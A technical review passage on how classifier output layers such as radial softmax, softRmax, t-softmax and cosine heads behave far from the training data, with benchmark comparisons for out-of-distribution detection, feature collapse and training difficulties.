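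*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion by tracing the internal mechanisms of a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines unfamiliar questions by default, and a signal for known names overrides the refusal. The model at first declined a question about an invented person, but it made up plausible details after the researchers artificially added signals of familiarity.

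Such defaults are unreliable in practice. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as fictitious diseases and festivals. Among six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the share of responses that treated the invention as real ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Averaged over the six models, the rate was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about what the term meant. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that fine-tuning models to reason step by step made them worse at declining unanswerable questions, even as their other answers became more accurate.

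## Whether distance from the data reaches the output layer

An output function receives only class scores, or at most a feature vector, so it can respond to an input's distance from the training data only if those scores or features reflect that distance. Radial softmax returns the class priors when every score is far from zero, and softRmax returns nearly equal probabilities when the score vector is far from every unit vector. The network determines how many inputs far from the training data meet these conditions.

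### Strips where radial softmax stays confident

In the last region that a ray enters, each score of a ReLU network has the form z_i = ⟨v_i, x⟩ + a_i. Radial softmax reverts to the priors along the ray unless ⟨v_i, x⟩ is zero for some class i. If no v_i is zero, the exceptional rays have measure zero, so radial softmax reverts to the priors along almost every ray.

However, a linear score z_i is zero along a whole hyperplane (a line, if there are two inputs). The inputs with |z_i| < t form a strip of width 2t/‖v_i‖ around it, and the strip extends to infinity if the linear region does. Inside the strip, class i is near its peak, so if the other scores are far from zero, its probability is close to its cap, however far the input is from the data.

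In this example, two equally common classes have caps of 0.99, so exp(c_i) = 49. The data for class 1 lie around (0, 8) and those for class 2 around (8, 0). With radial softmax, a network could fit them using the scores z_1 = x_1 and z_2 = x_2. With softmax, which gives the higher probability to the class with the higher score, it could use x_2 and x_1. With softRmax, it could use x_2/8 and x_1/8, which puts each class centre on its unit vector. The table gives the probability of class 1.

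| Input | Softmax | Radial softmax | softRmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 8), the centre of class 1 | 0.9997 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| (0, 100) | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.543 |
| (0, 1,000) | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.504 |
| (10, 1,000) | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.504 |
| (500, 800) | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

Radial softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 all the way up the vertical axis, but ten units to the side the probability is back at the prior. It exceeds 0.9 where |x_1| is below ln(49/4), or about 2.5, which makes a strip about 5 units wide. The strip also runs downwards, through (0, −1,000), and class 2 has a similar strip along the horizontal axis. Together, the two strips cover 32% of the circumference of a circle of radius 10 around the origin, 3.2% at radius 100, and 0.32% at radius 1,000. Every ray from the origin that does not follow an axis eventually leaves the strips, but at every distance some inputs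 still get 0.99.

Each strip covers a larger share of directions when the input has more dimensions. In D dimensions, the share inside one strip at a large distance R is about √(2D/π) × t/(‖v_i‖R). This falls as 1/R, as it does in the plane, but a random vector of length R has a component of only about R/√D along v_i, so it has to be longer to leave the strip. With the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, a strip of the same width would contain 11% of directions at R = 1,000, compared with 0.16% in the plane.

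Matching softmax near the data widens the strips further. With the peak at A = 10 and a total floor of κ = 1, the probability in the two-class example exceeds 0.9 whenever a score is within 8.6 of the peak. This makes each strip more than three times as wide as it is with caps of 0.99.

A network with hidden layers can avoid strips. With four ReLU units, it can compute z_1 = |x_1| + |x_2 − 8|, which is zero only at (0, 8), so class 1 gets a high probability only in a small diamond around that point. More generally, because a score is continuous, if it is positive at some inputs at distance R and negative at others, it must be zero somewhere at that distance. The zero set can therefore be bounded only if the score has the same sign at all sufficiently distant inputs.

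Training does not ensure that distance from the data reaches the output layer, and it may favour strips. For a class 1 example at (0, 9), one unit from the centre, the score x_1 is still at its peak and gives a probability of 0.990. The diamond-shaped score changes to 1, which lowers the probability to 0.974. A score that ignores variation within a class can therefore have a lower loss, and ignoring a direction creates a strip.

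### Directions that change no score

softRmax does not have strips of this kind, because a single growing score is enough to make its probabilities nearly equal. It fails when an input moves in a direction that leaves every score unchanged. Suppose the example has a third input, x_3, that neither score uses. softRmax gives a class 1 example with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 a probability of 0.988, and the result is the same if x_3 rises to a million. Softmax and radial softmax cannot detect the change either.

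Within one linear region of a network with D inputs, the K scores depend on at most K independent input directions, so at least D − K independent directions change none of the scores. A ten-class network on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs, has at least 3,062 such directions. Even if the head uses all 512 features of an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), at least 2,560 independent directions leave those features unchanged.

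softRmax still approaches equal probabilities along almost every ray, because a random direction nearly always has some component that affects the scores. If the K rows of V are independent, the share of directions in which the score vector stays near a unit vector falls as 1/R^K, compared with 1/R for a strip of radial softmax. But unfamiliar inputs do not come from random directions. A drifting sensor or a new background may change mainly what the network has learned to ignore. If one unit of such a change moves the scores by 0.001, the input has to move a thousand units to shift them by 1.

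### Feature collapse

These ignored directions are the linear form of a wider problem called feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a classifier may discard much of its input because relying on a few correlations can improve its performance on the training distribution. Pearce and colleagues measured feature overlap that is consistent with this.

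The usual remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the network may shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs x and x′:

L_1‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L_2‖x − x′‖

The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that the lower bound keeps unfamiliar inputs from being mapped to the same features as familiar ones, and that the upper bound keeps small input changes from drastically changing the features.

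The lower bound would also turn a guarantee about features into one about inputs. Suppose a head is within ε of its far-field value whenever the features are at least R from those of every training example. The head is then within ε of that value for every input at least R/L_1 from every training input.

No network with fewer features than input dimensions can satisfy the lower bound everywhere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous function that maps a sphere in D dimensions to fewer than D numbers must give the same output at some pair of opposite points. With 3,072 input dimensions and 512 features, a sphere of any radius R therefore contains two inputs that are 2R apart but have identical features. At best, the bound can hold on a narrower set of inputs, such as natural images.

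### Two ways to preserve distance

A gradient penalty adds a term to the loss that depends on how fast the network's output changes with its input. A one-sided penalty discourages only rapid changes, so a constant function would satisfy it. A two-sided penalty also discourages changes that are too slow. In the experiments of *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, the two-sided penalty made the features sensitive enough and the one-sided penalty did not. The paper describes its explanation for this difference as speculative. The penalty has no effect in directions orthogonal to the local Jacobian, the matrix of the output's derivatives, so collapse remains mathematically possible. Postels and colleagues add that the penalty is computationally demanding, because training has to differentiate the gradients themselves.

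Spectral normalization is cheaper. It rescales each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. This limits only stretching, but in a residual network it can also limit shrinking. Each block of such a network adds a correction g(x) to its input. If the correction changes by at most c times as much as the input, with c below 1, the triangle inequality gives

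(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

The factors multiply from block to block. With eight blocks and c = 0.9, the network could shrink a distance by a factor of 100 million or stretch it by a factor of 170. With c = 0.5, it could shrink a distance by a factor of 256 or stretch it by a factor of 26. The constraint prevents these blocks from shrinking distances to zero, but it allows severe shrinking and does not cover layers that reduce the number of dimensions.

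The evidence for bi-Lipschitz constraints is mixed. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested them with a ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-100, among other datasets. They reduced feature collapse, but most of the benefit came from the residual connections, which ordinary residual networks already have. Training the network to reconstruct its input, an alternative remedy, still let features irrelevant to the classes collapse completely.

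Preserving more information can also hurt. In the same study, forcing a digit classifier to encode colour lowered its performance on coloured OOD digits, perhaps because irrelevant features introduce spurious correlations. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) varied the two bounds with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Overly tight bounds made the model less flexible and its uncertainty estimates worse.

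Postels and colleagues tested several distance-preserving methods on gradually corrupted images and on street scenes in which the model labels every pixel. The methods detected OOD inputs well, but their uncertainty was a poor guide to how often the model was wrong as the images changed. Some of the constraints correlated only weakly with either kind of performance. The researchers point out that spectral normalization preserves Euclidean distance, and that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Two photographs of the same dog may differ more in pixel values than a photograph of a dog and one of a wolf.

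Feature collapse also affects distances measured outside the output function if they are computed from the same features. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues, 2022) gives a Bayesian network's weights a prior with standard deviation σ₀ + d, where d is a scaled distance from the input's features to the nearest training features. Since d is zero for training inputs, the method leaves training unchanged and can correct an existing Bayesian network. But if the network maps an unfamiliar input to nearly the same features as a training input, d is close to zero and the correction nearly disappears.

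### Six classifiers far from synthetic data

Several recent studies compare heads or detectors on the same data. They provide evidence about whether distance reaches the end of the network, but not about radial softmax, t-softmax or softRmax, which none of them includes.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* is the most direct test of how classifiers behave as distance from the training data grows without limit. It uses two equally common classes of points in the plane. Both classes surround the origin in all directions, but one extends further out. Most of the data lie within a radius of about 20 or 30. The study trained classifiers on 250 to 10,000 points, then tested them at radii of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000. For each neural method, it kept the best of 20 training runs.

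All six classifiers were fairly well calibrated on familiar data. Outside it, the four neural methods (an ensemble, a variant of it with a different loss, dropout and an evidential network) mostly gave one class a probability of about 1 and reported almost no uncertainty. On one of the two datasets, though, the evidential network gave noisy probabilities around 0.9. A Gaussian process stayed near 0.5 with high uncertainty. The sixth method, a mixture model that estimates the density of the data, started near 0.5 but drifted towards 1 as the training set grew, perhaps because of numerical errors.

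In a search over network sizes and training settings, some settings made the ReLU networks less extreme far from the training data, but those networks also performed badly on familiar data. Replacing ReLU with the bounded function tanh sometimes raised uncertainty far away without reducing accuracy.

Some of the extreme predictions were justified. Under the formulas that generated the second dataset, a point at a radius of 80 is about 60 million times as likely to belong to the wider class as to the other. The ReLU networks matched the true frequencies almost perfectly in the tails of this dataset, while the Gaussian process was underconfident there. A classifier that reverts to the priors loses this correct extrapolation but is protected when the trend does not continue.

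A further test removed the trend by giving both classes the same distribution, so the right answer was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the probabilities from the ensembles and dropout varied widely with the settings and the direction. With a suitable setting, the evidential network gave 0.5, but its estimated uncertainty was still almost zero.

### Training for distance, and adding it to confidence

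*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares four training objectives, using each to train a ResNet-18 five times. Cross-entropy is the standard objective. Prototype loss computes class probabilities from an example's distance to a learned centre for each class, and also pulls examples towards the centre of their own class. Triplet loss makes examples of the same class closer to each other than to those of other classes, and the distance to the nearest training example is then used to detect outliers. Average precision loss trains each class's score to rank examples of that class above examples of other classes.

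They used the OpenOOD benchmark, which separates near outliers from far ones. Near outliers resemble the training images more closely. For CIFAR-10, the near outliers include CIFAR-100 photographs, and the far ones include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The table gives the AUROC for near outliers, then for far ones.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
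| Cross-entropy | 0.882, 0.910 | 0.809, 0.805 | 0.835, 0.912 |
| Prototype | 0.879, 0.913 | 0.800, 0.799 | 0.808, 0.897 |
| Triplet | 0.889, 0.923 | 0.770, 0.805 | 0.744, 0.847 |
| Average precision | 0.888, 0.923 | 0.793, 0.777 | 0.825, 0.905 |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent. Triplet loss, the only method that measured the distance to training examples, did slightly better on CIFAR-10 but much worse on near outliers when there were more classes. Its accuracy on ImageNet-200 was 68.1%, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy.

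Prototype loss uses class terms that are Gaussian functions of distance, which makes it equivalent to softmax with linear scores. Its results are therefore not evidence against slowly decaying heads. The comparison also covers only one network architecture and changes the loss and the detection score together, so it does not separate their effects.

Pulling examples towards their class centre might harm detection. Ray (2026) tested this in *Don't Collapse Your Features* with a detector that combines the distance to the nearest class centre, the similarity to the class centres and the entropy of the predicted probabilities, all taken from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Training with centre loss, which adds the same kind of pull to cross-entropy, gave an average AUROC of 0.937 on house numbers, CIFAR-100 photographs and noise, compared with 0.948 without it. Accuracy was slightly higher with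 centre loss, at 93.4% compared with 93.1%.

This comparison used one training run for each version. Over five runs with centre loss, the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085 and ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, so a difference of 0.012 could be partly chance. Ray's detector also outperformed all the baselines, but unlike them it had been trained on 5,000 house numbers and on noise images. Ray writes that leaving the house numbers out of training made detection worse, but the reported AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.916 to 0.922.

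A better-calibrated head does not necessarily detect outliers well. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) report a calibration error of 0.010 for a head with learned class prototypes, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for ten other methods. The head's AUROC for OOD detection was 0.802.

On familiar inputs, using distance can even make it harder to detect a classifier's mistakes. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether the distance from an image's features to the centre of the predicted class helps to find a CIFAR-10 classifier's mistakes. Distance separated mistakes from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence. A logistic regression that combined distance with confidence and entropy scored 0.881, lower than confidence alone.

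The difference was largest among the predictions each method ranked as most reliable. The top 5,000 contained 8 errors when ranked by entropy, 34 with all three signals, and 48 with distance alone. Misclassified images were further from their class centre on average, but many correctly classified images were also far away. A head that reduces confidence with distance could therefore lower confidence in correct predictions on unusual but familiar images. Gogulapati used one training run, a simple distance measure and no out-of-distribution inputs, so the result does not show how well distance detects unfamiliar images.

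### Near, far and extreme outliers

The broadest current comparison covers 22 existing detectors and a new one on natural, medical and industrial images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, add a category of extreme outliers, which come from an entirely different domain. These are some of the AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

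| Detector | CIFAR-100 (near) | SVHN (far) | Tissue samples (extreme) | Industrial images (extreme) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.872 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 0.814 |
| Energy | 0.862 | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.784 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.887 | 0.953 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.899 | 0.928 | 0.917 | 0.892 |
| PRISM | 0.884 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

Energy, the logarithm of softmax's denominator, uses only the scores. The Mahalanobis method fits a Gaussian to the last-layer features of each class and measures an input's distance to the closest one, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction. PRISM, the new method, combines features from early and late layers.

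Softmax confidence detected industrial images less well than it detected CIFAR-100 photographs, although the industrial images have far less in common with the training data. Mahalanobis distance was better at detecting the industrial images than the photographs. The last-layer features evidently contained information about how unusual the industrial images were, but much of it did not reach the softmax confidence.

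Other datasets show this loss more clearly. For a network trained on industrial images of wheat, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.399, which is worse than chance, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.986. An output function that used the features could have detected nearly all of these outliers. For a network trained on endoscopy videos, softmax confidence averaged 0.400, Mahalanobis distance 0.737, and PRISM 0.926. Much of the useful information was already missing from this network's last layer, so even a head that used all of that layer's features would have had less information for detecting outliers.

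Energy had an AUROC of only 0.261 on the wheat task. This detector expects outliers to have low scores, so the result means that outliers usually scored higher than the familiar images, contrary to the general tendency Kang and colleagues found. Radial softmax folds back scores that rise past its peak, so it could in principle reduce confidence in such cases. This would require the outliers' scores to go well beyond the training range, and the AUROC does not show whether they did.

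Detecting near outliers takes different information from detecting far ones. With ImageNet as the training data and an especially similar set of photographs as the outliers, PRISM had an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.755 for a version of Mahalanobis distance that uses only late features. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) found a similar trade-off on images of plankton. A method that measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features worked well on far outliers but poorly on near ones. Energy and two related methods did better on near outliers than on far ones.

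Even the extreme outliers have pixel values in the normal range, so these benchmarks do not test unlimited distance from the training data. PRISM would not necessarily respond to such distance. It scales each layer's features to length 1 before measuring distance, so the distance it measures has a fixed upper limit.

Near outliers are hard to detect even with detectors built on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.967 on textures but only 0.842 on NINCO, which contains photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 18% of the textures and 61% of the NINCO photographs.

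## What decaying scores and capped probabilities cost near the training data

Even if the features preserve distance from the training data, an output layer designed to revert to class priors has to learn from training examples, few of which lie where it reverts. It also loses some of the properties that make softmax easy to train, since its gradients can vanish while a prediction is still wrong and its probabilities may stop well short of 1. Most of the direct evidence on radial softmax comes from Vagel's experiments comparing it with softmax, first on toy data and then on images.

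### Two moons and eight moons

Vagel trained networks in pairs that differed only in their output function. Training adjusted the floor parameters b_i and the peak parameters c_i along with the weights. In each pair, both networks classified every test point correctly, so only their confidence differed.

In the two moons dataset, each class is one of two interlocking crescents. After 400 passes through the data, the softmax network was almost certain of its prediction everywhere except in a narrow band between the classes. The radial softmax network was roughly 90% confident around the crescents, and its confidence fell gradually to 50% over large areas further out.

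The eight moons dataset has four such pairs of crescents in a square grid, with 8,000 training points. Radial softmax did even better when each crescent was its own class. On a line going right from the centre of the data, beyond the point (2, 1), it gave each of the eight classes a probability of about 12%, close to the class priors of 12.5%. Softmax gave one class nearly all the probability on the same line. But radial softmax also gave one class almost 100% near one corner of the square that Vagel sampled around the data. A strip of near-zero scores running through that corner would explain this.

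The third dataset used the same eight crescents but only two classes, and here radial softmax failed. Over about three quarters of the area around the data, confidence fell only to about 95%. The learned parameters show the cause:

| | Two moons | Eight moons, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| b_1, b_2 | −2.091, −1.880 | −4.957, −0.414 |
| c_1, c_2 | 2.123, 1.874 | 4.835, 2.142 |
| Far-field value | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.01, 0.99 |
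| Probability caps | 0.982, 0.982 | 0.995, 0.999 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The classes were equally common in both datasets, so the far-field values should have been 0.5 for each class. They were close to that on two moons, but on the two-class version of eight moons the network gave class 2 a far-field probability near 1.

### Why nearby data barely constrain the floors

Let f_i be the share of class i's term that comes from its floor. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to b_i is f_i(s_i − 1) if i is the true class, and f_i s_i if it is not.

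If two equally common classes have caps of 0.99, each floor is 0.5 and each peak adds 49. For an example at the peak of its own class, with its other score far from zero, the derivative is about −0.0001 for the true class's floor and 0.01 for the other floor. A training step on this example mainly lowers the wrong class's floor, which raises the true class's cap. Easy examples from both classes therefore push both floors down instead of pulling them towards the ratio of the class priors.

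The floors get a strong signal only from examples whose true class has a score far from zero. If both scores are far from zero, the derivatives are −0.5 and 0.5, fifty times as large as the 0.01 from the easy example. If all the examples were like this, floors proportional to the class shares would minimize the loss. In practice, training tends to fit the floors to the class shares among the few examples that depend on them. Kang and colleagues found something similar for the offsets in a network's last layer, where the hardest training examples set the default.

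Vagel leaves the failure on the two-class data open, but this dependence on a few examples could explain it. Suppose early in training, more examples of class 2 than of class 1 have both scores far from zero. Training then raises the floor of class 2, and the floor alone classifies those examples correctly. Their class 2 scores now have almost no gradient, so training barely moves them back towards zero.

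The final parameters fit this explanation. A class 2 example with both scores far from zero has a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.69 if the floors were equal. The network can also classify with a single score. When z_2 is far from zero, the network predicts class 1 if z_1 is within about 5.3 of zero and class 2 otherwise. Vagel points to two places outside the data, one with scores of 30 and 60 and one with scores of 70 and 50. All four peak terms have vanished at both places, so they get the same prediction of class 2.

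The difficulty also arises with output layers other than radial softmax. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) describes a classifier that separates the probability of a class from the probability that an input is in-distribution, and concludes that "there is no principled way to learn" the in-distribution probability without OOD examples.

The class priors don't need to be learned, because anyone can compute them from the label counts in the training set. Vagel made the floors trainable so that users would not have to know the class distribution, but fixing each floor at the log of its class prior, b_i = ln π_i, would have avoided this failure. The peak heights are harder to choose, because label counts don't determine the right cap.

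### A cap that was lower than necessary

Vagel repeated the two-class experiment with b_i fixed at 0.01 and c_i at 1 for both classes, which makes the far-field value exactly 0.5. Because b_i is an exponent, each floor is exp(0.01), or about 1.01, while each peak adds only exp(1), or about 2.72. This caps the probability at (2.72 + 1.01) / (2.72 + 2 × 1.01) = 0.79, which matches the 80% maximum and 20% minimum that Vagel reports.

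The network again classified all the test points correctly, although Vagel trained it for 1,200 passes instead of 800. Its confidence faded gradually with distance from the data. Most points on the square around the data still had probabilities far from 0.5. Along a line to the right, the score of class 1 grew steadily and the probabilities slowly approached 0.5.

The far-field value can be right without such a low cap. If b_i were ln 0.01 (about −4.6) and c_i stayed at 1, the far-field value would still be 0.5, but the cap would be 0.996.

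### Results on images

For the image experiments, Vagel used a small convolutional network on MNIST and a 19-layer residual network on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The parameters b_i and c_i started equal and were trainable. All results are averages over five runs. In both tables, the softmax result comes first and the radial softmax result second.

| Training data | Test error | Mean confidence on test images |
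|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.56%, 0.55% | 0.990, 0.989 |
| SVHN | 3.57%, 3.48% | 0.978, 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.48%, 8.77% | 0.949, 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.89%, 32.67% | 0.748, 0.701 |

Radial softmax changed accuracy only slightly. It made fewer errors than softmax on the two digit datasets and more on the two photograph datasets, with the largest increase, 0.8 percentage points, on CIFAR-100. Its lower confidence on CIFAR-100 was partly an improvement, because the softmax network's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, and the radial softmax network's by 2.8.

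| Training data | OOD images | Mean confidence | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.818, 0.820 | 0.889, 0.890 | 0.351, 0.358 |
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.690, 0.680 | 0.968, 0.975 | 0.142, 0.130 |
| MNIST | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 0.494, 0.492 | 0.995, 0.995 | 0.006, 0.001 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.722, 0.665 | 0.939, 0.945 | 0.339, 0.278 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.723, 0.664 | 0.935, 0.943 | 0.342, 0.281 |
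| SVHN | Classrooms | 0.728, 0.663 | 0.938, 0.951 | 0.348, 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.743, 0.750 | 0.887, 0.869 | 0.683, 0.732 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.767, 0.746 | 0.885, 0.845 | 0.712, 0.709 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.735, 0.687 | 0.878, 0.888 | 0.674, 0.610 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.571, 0.455 | 0.701, 0.755 | 0.837, 0.826 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.562, 0.500 | 0.715, 0.713 | 0.852, 0.854 |
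| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 0.549, 0.477 | 0.725, 0.734 | 0.849, 0.848 |

The networks trained on house numbers improved most clearly. Their mean confidence on unfamiliar photographs fell by about 0.06, while their confidence on house numbers hardly changed. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 had the clearest losses. Their AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.869 on house numbers, where their confidence also rose slightly, and by 0.040 on CIFAR-100 photographs.

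Across the twelve pairings, radial softmax lowered mean confidence in ten and raised AUROC in eight, but the average gain in AUROC was only 0.004. Vagel does not report how much the results varied between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In the thesis's abstract, Vagel claims that radial softmax can reduce overconfidence in almost all cases, but in the discussion he describes the improvements on images as small.

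None of these networks came close to the class priors on the photographs. The CIFAR-10 networks had a mean confidence of 0.75 on house numbers, where full reversion would give 0.1. The best CIFAR-100 result was 0.455, compared with a prior of 0.01. Vagel suspects that deep networks learn their overconfidence in the many hidden layers, where a new output function has little influence. Badly learned floors are another possible cause, but Vagel doesn't report the values of b_i and c_i for the image networks.

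Training must have raised the peaks far above the floors. With all parameters equal at the start of training, the cap on confidence is 2/(K + 1), or 0.18 for ten classes, but the MNIST networks reached a mean confidence of 0.989. If all ten classes had the same floor and the same peak, c_i − b_i must have grown from 0 to at least 6.7, which makes each peak about 800 times as high as its floor.

### Loss floors and vanishing gradients

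With a cap of M_i, the loss on an example of class i cannot fall below −ln M_i. This minimum is 0.01 for a cap of 0.99, which is negligible compared with most test losses, and 0.24 for Vagel's fixed cap of 0.79. The initial cap is much more restrictive. With 100 classes, the lowest possible loss at the start of training is 3.92, while guessing gives 4.61. For any number of classes, the loss can fall by at most ln 2, or 0.69, before the peaks rise, however well the features separate the classes.

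Vanishing gradients may be a more serious problem. The next table shows a training example from one of ten equally common classes, with caps of 0.99. The nine wrong classes all have scores far from zero, and the true class's score varies.

| Distance of the true class's score from zero | Probability of the true class | Loss | Size of the gradient for that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (just off the peak) | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
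| 5 | 0.437 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 2.27 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.100 | 2.30 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 2.30 | 0.000002 |

At a distance of 20, the example still has the loss of a blind guess, but its gradient is too small for training to correct the prediction. If one of the wrong classes were at its peak instead, the gradient for that class would be nearly 1, and training would push the class's score away from zero. Once that score was far enough from zero, the example would have the class priors as its prediction and almost no gradient, as in the table.

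Softmax avoids this problem, as Cho argued. Its loss is also convex in the scores, so with fixed features and a linear final layer, training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss of radial softmax levels off for large scores, so it cannot be convex.

It is hard to make an output layer revert to class priors without causing vanishing gradients. If the output settles at a fixed value as the scores move away from zero, further changes in the scores eventually stop affecting the loss. The design can only change how quickly this happens. In softRmax, the gradient falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance from the unit vectors, much more slowly than the exponential decay in radial softmax. Sensible initial weights can keep most examples out of the region where the gradient is close to zero, and Vagel's accuracies suggest that the networks mostly avoided it.

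Radial softmax also has a kink at zero, where the slope of the loss abruptly changes sign. With a constant step size, gradient descent can jump back and forth across zero. Just off zero, the slope is 0.01 with a cap of 0.99 and about 0.16 with Vagel's fixed parameters, so a higher cap makes the kink milder. Replacing |z| with √(z² + δ²) − δ, for a small positive δ, would smooth the kink and still meet all four of Vagel's requirements.

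Decaying class terms can also help near the data. Wang and Loog point out that a softmax network can lower its loss by enlarging its weights, which makes the probabilities change more steeply at the class boundary without moving it. A softRmax network has to place each example's score vector near a unit vector, so large weights don't help in the same way. They argue that training instead moves the boundary further from the examples. Under a weak version of the fast gradient sign attack, with ε = 0.1, their softRmax network classified 49.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and softmax 17.6%. Some of this robustness may come from the decay, because an attack that follows the gradient can push an image into the flat region without changing its predicted class.

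### How high each head's probabilities can go

The heads limit their highest probability in different ways. The table assumes K equally common classes and gives examples for K = 10.

| Head | Highest probability | Examples for ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Approaches 1 as the scores move apart | No cap |
| Radial softmax, floors summing to 1 | (exp(c_i) + 1/K) / (exp(c_i) + 1) | 0.18 if exp(c_i) = 0.1, 0.99 if exp(c_i) = 89 |
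| softRmax | 1, at the class's unit vector | No cap |
| t-softmax, ν = 1, centres D apart | About (1 + D²) / (K + D²) | 0.92 if D = 10, 0.99 if D = 30 |
| Evidential, evidence at most E per class | (E + 1) / (E + K) | 0.92 if E = 100, 0.99 if E = 890 |
| Cosine, scale s, evenly spread classes | 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−sK/(K − 1))) | 0.25 if s = 1, 0.99 if s = 6.1 |

The entry for t-softmax is the probability at a class centre, which is slightly below the true maximum. Antonello and Garner learn the centres during training, so training can raise this cap by moving them apart, but this delays reversion. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 requires centres about 10 apart, and the output does not come within 0.01 of equal probabilities until about 500 from the centres. The evidential entry assumes a base count of 1 per class and a limit on the evidence. Heads with ReLU or softplus evidence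 have no such limit.

Only softRmax can reach a probability of exactly 1 with finite scores. With radial softmax and the cosine head, the designer can set the cap in advance if c_i or s stays fixed during training.

### Cosine heads have bounded scores that do not decay

A cosine head divides the feature vector and each class's weight vector by their lengths. The score of class i is then s cos θ_i, where θ_i is the angle between the two vectors and s is the scale. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These heads are common in face recognition, where systems compare faces by the angle between their features. *NormFace* trained with cosine similarity and improved results on a face verification benchmark by 0.2% to 0.4%, but found that training with normalised features was not straightforward.

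A low cap is one of the difficulties. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, prove that for classes of equal size, the average cross-entropy loss of a cosine head is at least

log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−sK/(K − 1)))

The loss reaches this minimum when every feature vector points in the same direction as its class's weight vector and the weight vectors are evenly spread, which requires at least K − 1 feature dimensions. With ten classes and s = 1, the minimum is 1.38, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25 for the true class. *Deep Hyperspherical Learning* (2017) also notes that the loss is very hard to make small when the features have length 1. It recommends using a much larger length or training with ordinary softmax first.

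Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, derive the scale needed for a desired probability P at the class centres:

s ≥ ((K − 1)/K) ln((K − 1)P / (1 − P))

Reaching a probability of 0.99 for every class requires a scale of at least 6.1 with ten classes and 13.8 with 10,000. Training has been found to converge poorly or not at all when the scale is too small.

Too large a scale causes a different problem, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) show in *AdaCos*. They observed that the angles between a feature vector and the wrong classes' weight vectors stay close to 90 degrees during training. If those angles are exactly 90 degrees, a head with 2,000 classes and s = 64 already gives the true class a probability of 0.5 at an angle of 83 degrees. The loss then does little to correct an example whose features barely point towards its class. With s = 10, the probability cannot exceed 0.92,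 so the loss still penalizes an example whose angle is zero. As a compromise, they suggest a fixed scale of √2 ln(K − 1), which is about 10.7 for 2,000 classes.

Experiments by Li and colleagues show both effects. At s = 64, all their networks classified the training images perfectly, but the features of each class were comparatively spread out and the classes less well separated. At s = 0.1, classification was very poor, though the features were better than at s = 64. Moderate scales gave the best results for both. Features are worse at large scales because the gradient from a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as the scale grows. A moderate cap can therefore improve the features by preserving the gradient on examples that the network already gets right.

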